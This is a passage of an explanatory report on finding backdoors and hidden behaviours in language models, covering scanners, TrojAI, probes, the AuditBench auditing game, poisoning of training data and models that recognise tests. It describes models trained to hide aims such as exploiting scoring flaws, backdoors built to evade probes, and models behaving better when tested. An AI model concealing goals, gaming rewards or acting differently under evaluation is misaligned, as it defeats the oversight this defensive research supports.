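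Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

Outside researchers have since tested one of its assumptions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a famous series of novels. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used simple sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that a trigger based on a subject may leak less readily than a fixed phrase. The paper's own method ranked that text second out of 512, between two texts of meaningless numbers. The text would not have activated the backdoor, so an investigator would have learned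 roughly where to look but not what the trigger was.

Another scanner had more trouble with clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test of it on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner classed clean models as "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, although it could not link these to any harmful action. An organisation that rejected every suspicious model would have few left to use, so the rating is useful mainly as a reason for further tests.

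### Signals inside the model

The largest public programme on this problem is TrojAI, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares two approaches. The first looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when similar models are available for reference, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. The second searches for an input that activates the backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner does. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew larger.

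Both approaches may struggle with backdoors that do not always work. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones in a test where each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, performance dropped only slightly. Hu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker may be content with an unreliable backdoor if the agent meets the trigger often.

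TrojAI also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that work like backdoors but that nobody planted. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may rely on the grass to identify cows, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it. A working trigger found by a scanner is therefore a real danger, even though it doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

Another method is to monitor the model in use and catch the backdoor when its trigger appears. This can be done with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 99% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect) at detecting imminent misbehaviour in laboratory models with planted backdoors. Some of these probes were built without knowledge of the trigger.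 The score might be lower for another family of models, or for a backdoor designed to evade the probe.

How well a probe works depends on what it looks for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English to French or German, and found internal features that identified the phrase almost perfectly. But in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a probe for a similar model's working language still classified it as English through most of the later stages of processing, even though the output would be French. Someone looking only for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

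Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knew the bad behaviour and was looking for the situation that caused it. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

Not all hidden behaviour depends on a rare trigger. Researchers test whether investigators can discover hidden behaviour by running auditing games, in which one group trains a model to behave badly and other groups try to work out how. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and its makers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the aim. This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden aim, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits would succeed.

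In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. These combinations produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time.

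With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse, and one tool meant to make the models more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they did not have.

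The most useful tools often worked by extracting information about the model's training data, as Microsoft's scanner does. One of the 14 behaviours was to praise the work of Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

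The success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. It averaged 22.2% across tools on models trained on example conversations and then trained more thoroughly to conceal the behaviour, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect, so this lower figure is probably the better guide. Even that figure may be too high, because the models had been altered for a single purpose, which can leave clearer traces than behaviour acquired more gradually.

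AuditBench also does not measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows to look for one, whereas a ministry would not know whether its model had one. A fairer test would include clean models and let the investigator conclude that nothing was wrong.

Banerjee and Aarne think that conversation alone is unlikely to reveal backdoors, but that examining a model's internals often can. AuditBench's best tools did not look inside the model, but this does not contradict their view, because none of the behaviours in AuditBench depends on a secret phrase. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, and the investigator found these reliably through conversation alone. Others appear only in a particular context, such as a discussion of AI legislation, but an investigator can create that context by raising the subject. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and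 Roger planted rarely came up, and questioning mostly failed to find it.

### Auditing the training data

A developer can also look for the poisoned text itself instead of its effects, but the amount of training text makes this difficult. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. They calculate that an attacker could still get enough through to create a backdoor by planting about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. The calculation assumes that a few hundred documents getting past the filter would be enough even at that scale, which nobody has shown.

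It also assumes the filter misses documents at random. But a filter that detects one poisoned document will probably detect others like it, and if it misses one, it may miss them all. The attacker's success would then depend less on the amount of text than on finding a kind the filter misses. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

Stricter filters also remove more clean text. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of it, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Developers can measure how much poison a filter misses by planting harmless copies of known attacks, but they learn little from this about attacks that no one has thought of.

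Searching the training data is easier once someone knows what the model does wrong. If a model favours one country's weapons, for example, the developer can look for data about those weapons rather than for anything suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne consider this problem more manageable but still unsolved. The developer would need to have kept records of where each piece of data came from and how it was altered.

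### Who can run these checks

| Method | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions and a running sum | Access to the model and a record of earlier answers | Any user |
| Comparison with an approved version | The weights in use and the developer's signed record | The developer or host; anyone with open weights, if the record is public |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | The developer; anyone, for an open-weight model |
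| Probes | The model's internal activity, and examples to train the probe | Whoever runs the model |
| Statistical analysis of weights | The weights and, ideally, similar models known to be clean | The developer; researchers, for some open-weight models |
| Data audit | The training data and records of its origin | Usually only the developer |

A ministry that rents a model through an online service can normally use only the first method. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can use most of the others, but it will seldom have the training data. A clean reference model may also be hard to find. If a contractor has adapted an open model for the ministry, the original can serve as the reference, provided it is clean.

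For everything else, the ministry depends on the developer or on an outside auditor to whom the developer gives access. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that specialist security companies test a developer's checks by trying to poison models on isolated copies of its systems. They are unsure how to do this for pre-training, because testers would have to follow the poison through a model's entire development to find out whether it survived.

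### When a model recognises a test

All the methods that rely on a model's answers can also give misleading results if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. An attacker could cause the same problem without any plan by the model, by choosing a trigger that is common in real work but absent from tests.

A fixed set of questions is especially easy to recognise as a test because it looks the same every week. The questions may also leak into later training data, and the model could then do well on them without improving at anything else. Testers can reduce both problems by drawing tasks from real past work, mixing them with ordinary requests and keeping some in reserve. But changing the tasks makes it harder to compare results with the baseline, so each new set has to overlap with the old one for a while.

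Reading a model's internal activity may help, because it can show signs that the model recognised a test even when its answer is harmless. Researchers can then suppress those signs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Both steps require the model's weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may no longer show the signal the probe was built to detect.
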